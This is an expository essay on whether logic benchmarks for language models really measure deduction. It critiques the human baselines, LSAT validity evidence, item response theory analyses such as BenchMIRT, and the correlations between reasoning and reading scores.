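JustLogic's 18 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and paid $24 an hour. They gave 126 answers to 42 questions, and Chen and colleagues report a 95% interval of 64.7% to 80.0% for their average accuracy. Four people answered all seven of their questions correctly, so the paper lists the highest human accuracy as 100% and notes that every model scored lower. But a person with a true accuracy of 73% would get all seven right about 11% of the time, so about two perfect scores would be expected even if all 18 participants were equally good. A model with GPT-5.5's accuracy of 88.8% would get all seven right on 44% of such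 tests.

Chen and colleagues also compared people and models on the 42 shared questions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 all scored above the human average, but only R1's lead was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 did significantly better than R1 on the largest set of questions both models answered, so its lead over people was probably not significant here because there were too few questions.

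LogiEval's human level is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues say they used historical passing rates, and a passing rate is normally the share of candidates who reach the pass mark. If the pass mark were 60% and every candidate scored 65%, the passing rate would be 100%, and a model that scored 90% would appear below human level. The dataset also records the share of people who got each question right, so some of the "passing rates" may be accuracies.

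In the same paper, six of the seven models scored above the human figure of 85.2% on argument analysis, one of them by only half a point. The seventh, R1, scored 81.2%, although the paper claims that models consistently outperformed people on this task.

### Questions that are hard for people but not for models

A human average also hides which questions people find hard. Liu and colleagues compare people and models on five LogiEval questions, with seven model answers to each:

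| People who were right | Model answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 18% | 86% |
| 31% | 0% |
| 41% | 100% |
| 63% | 0% |
| 85% | 100% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is slightly positive (about 0.3), although the paper describes the relationship as inverse, with models solving hard questions and failing medium ones. Five questions are too few to establish a general pattern, but the fourth row is still informative because most people solved a question that no model did.

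*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a similar problem with ranking people and models on one scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single measure of difficulty fits both. A model can therefore match the human average while failing questions that most people find easy.

### Why an exam's validity does not carry over to models

A benchmark made from exam questions is not necessarily supported by the examiners' evidence that their test works. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), for example, checks whether LSAT scores predict students' first-year law school grades. LSAC's *LSAT Validity* cites a 1950 report that found a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and describes current results as very similar. LSAC's most recent studies cover people who took the test between about 2016 and 2024, according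 to its *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results*.

This evidence is about human candidates working under a time limit. Someone who can analyse an unfamiliar argument in a minute or two can usually also follow a lecture, remember a case the next week and write an essay about it. The LSAT tests only a few of these abilities directly, but it predicts grades because the abilities tend to be correlated in people. That correlation may not hold for a model, which may also have seen the questions before and can often write thousands of words of reasoning before answering.

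The correlation also describes differences among law students, so it can't be applied to other kinds of test-takers. To get comparable evidence for models, researchers would have to test many of them on LSAT questions and on a practical task, such as finding contradictions in contracts, and see whether LSAT scores predict scores on that task.

### The end of the LSAT's logic games

In August 2024, LSAC replaced the LSAT's logic games, the questions closest to pure deduction, with a second section of logical reasoning questions, which are about short written arguments. LSAC's *What to Expect Starting With the August 2024 LSAT* traces the change to a 2019 settlement with two blind people, who objected that they could not draw the diagrams that help to solve the games.

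LSAC rescored 218,243 past LSAT sessions without the logic games. The mean score rose from 150.82 to 150.83, most individual scores moved by one point or less, and the correlation between scores and first-year grades changed by less than 0.01. The first real test without the games had 22,448 takers. Krinsky's *August 2024* reports that first-time takers averaged 0.04 points more than first-time takers the previous August.

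The stable mean is weak evidence, because individual scores can go up and down while the mean stays the same. The figures for individuals and for grades are better evidence, but they may understate the effect of dropping the games. The games were one of four scored sections in the rescored sessions, where two of the others were logical reasoning, but they were one of only three just before the change.

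Earlier research helps explain why the change had so little effect on predicting grades. LSAC's *LSAT Item-Type Validity Study* compared the three kinds of question using law students who started between 2008 and 2010. Law schools admit mostly high scorers, which narrows the range of scores and weakens any correlation with grades, so the study estimated what the correlations would be if every applicant had enrolled. The estimates were 0.51 for logical reasoning, 0.40 for reading comprehension and 0.28 for logic games.

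LSAC could drop logic games from the LSAT without losing much of the test's ability to predict law school grades. Those grades depend on much besides deduction, so this doesn't make the games a poor test of deduction. A benchmark builder who left them out would lose some of the most suitable questions for measuring it. New LSAT papers no longer include games that could be used in a benchmark such as AR-LSAT, and a perfect score on the April 2025 LSAT covers only reading and argument questions.

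### How benchmark papers support their claims

Bean and colleagues reviewed how builders of language model benchmarks justify their claims about what their tests measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for relevant terms. GPT-4o mini then screened the 2,189 matches, and 29 experts chose and reviewed the final 445.

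| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Take questions from exams or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Compare results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Include a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Use statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned an ability whose meaning is disputed. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders define the ability, test it separately from other skills, choose representative questions and explain the limits of reused data. They also recommend checking for contamination, comparing models statistically, analysing errors and arguing explicitly that the test is valid. For example, they suggest testing separately whether a model can follow the answer format, so that a formatting failure isn't mistaken for a reasoning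 failure.

The percentages are approximate because most papers had only one main reviewer, and in a sample of 46 that had two, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The review records what papers report, not whether their tests are valid. The 53.4%, for instance, includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design was more realistic. The review doesn't cover LogiQA, which appeared at a conference outside the sample, but LogiQA's human baseline has the most common weakness in the table. Of the five human baselines for logic tests, only JustLogic's has a margin of error.

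### Estimating ability from individual answers

Researchers can also study what a benchmark measures by looking for patterns in which models get which questions right. The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from human testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (*b*), the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and to 88% when it is two units higher. A computer finds the values of θ and *b* that best fit all the recorded answers.

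If every model answers the same questions, this method adds little to an ordinary average. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that on one dataset the two scores had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models identically. The method is more useful for saving money, because a tester who knows each question's difficulty can give a model only the questions that reveal most about its ability.

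A version with several abilities can help to show what a test measures. With two abilities, θ − *b* becomes

*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ show how strongly the question depends on each ability. Suppose θ₁ is deduction and θ₂ is reading. A short logic puzzle in plain words should have a high *a*₁ and a low *a*₂, while a question that asks for the main point of a dense passage should have the reverse.

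The research institute Ai2 used this approach in September 2026 for *BenchMIRT*, which analysed the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers gave the program no information about the purpose of any benchmark. The analysis found two abilities, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning. Repeated analyses found the same two.

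Scores on the reasoning benchmarks mostly followed general reasoning ability, as their builders intended. Scores on BBQ, which is meant to test for social bias, did too. To answer one BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, a model has to keep track of who did what as well as avoid a stereotype about age. A low score on BBQ may therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than bias.

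*BenchMIRT* doesn't show whether deduction is a separate ability. Ten of the 16 benchmarks were about safety and the other six covered broad reasoning, so a separate deduction ability was unlikely to appear. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could reveal different abilities. Ai2 also found that a benchmark's plain average predicted slightly better how models would rank on unseen questions.

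Using these methods on models at all is also a problem, because benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the methods assume (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*). An examiner may have results from hundreds of thousands of candidates, whereas *BenchMIRT* had 100 models. Many language models are also versions of one another or share much of their training data, so 100 models provide less information than 100 unrelated test-takers would.

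### Is deduction separate from reading and general ability?

In people, it seems to be partly separate from reading. The LSAC study that compared question types also gives the correlations between them:

| Pair of question types | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning and reading comprehension | 0.74 |
| Logic games and logical reasoning | 0.57 |
| Logic games and reading comprehension | 0.44 |

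Logical reasoning questions, which ReClor uses, overlap heavily with reading even in people. Logic games overlap with it much less. A partial correlation estimates how far two scores still go together among people with the same score on a third test:

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

After controlling for reading comprehension, the correlation between logic games and logical reasoning scores is about 0.39. The two sections therefore seem to share something beyond reading, and deduction is an obvious candidate. Some of the 0.39 may still reflect reading ability that the comprehension section did not measure.

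There is less evidence from models. In 2020, training RoBERTa on the RACE reading exams before ReClor raised its ReClor score from 55.6% to 65.1%. Yu and colleagues found that the same training markedly improved another model, XLNet, on the harder questions about an argument's main point and about which option has the most support. These question types need less logic than most of the others, which fits the idea that training on reading exams improves reading more than deduction.

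The same extra training did not improve scores on LogiQA, where a smaller RoBERTa scored 35.1% with it and 35.3% without it. RoBERTa also got 40% of the longest LogiQA questions right, compared with 31% of the shortest. Both results suggest that reading was not the main obstacle, but RoBERTa scored so close to chance on LogiQA that the results could also mean it had learned very little at all.

Newer models do well on several logic tests at once, which might look like evidence of a general ability to deduce. But newer models are better at almost everything. Suppose two deduction tests have a correlation of 0.90 across models, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with a test of general knowledge. The partial correlation between the deduction tests is then

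(0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.95²) = −0.03

Scores on the two tests are uncorrelated once general ability is taken into account. A high correlation is especially easy to get when the sample runs from the weak models of 2023 to the best of 2026, because correlations tend to rise with the range of ability in the sample. For the same reason, the LSAT's correlation with grades is lower when law schools admit only high scorers.

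A better study would give many models of similar general ability two deduction tests in different formats, such as JustLogic and AR-LSAT, along with reading questions about the same passages. For the choir premises, a reading question might be "Who cannot read music?", which can be answered directly from the text, while the deduction question is "Who cannot be a member?" If the two deduction scores correlate more closely with each other than with the reading scores, the tests are probably measuring deduction. If they don't, a high score may mean only that the model reads well or is good at tests in general.
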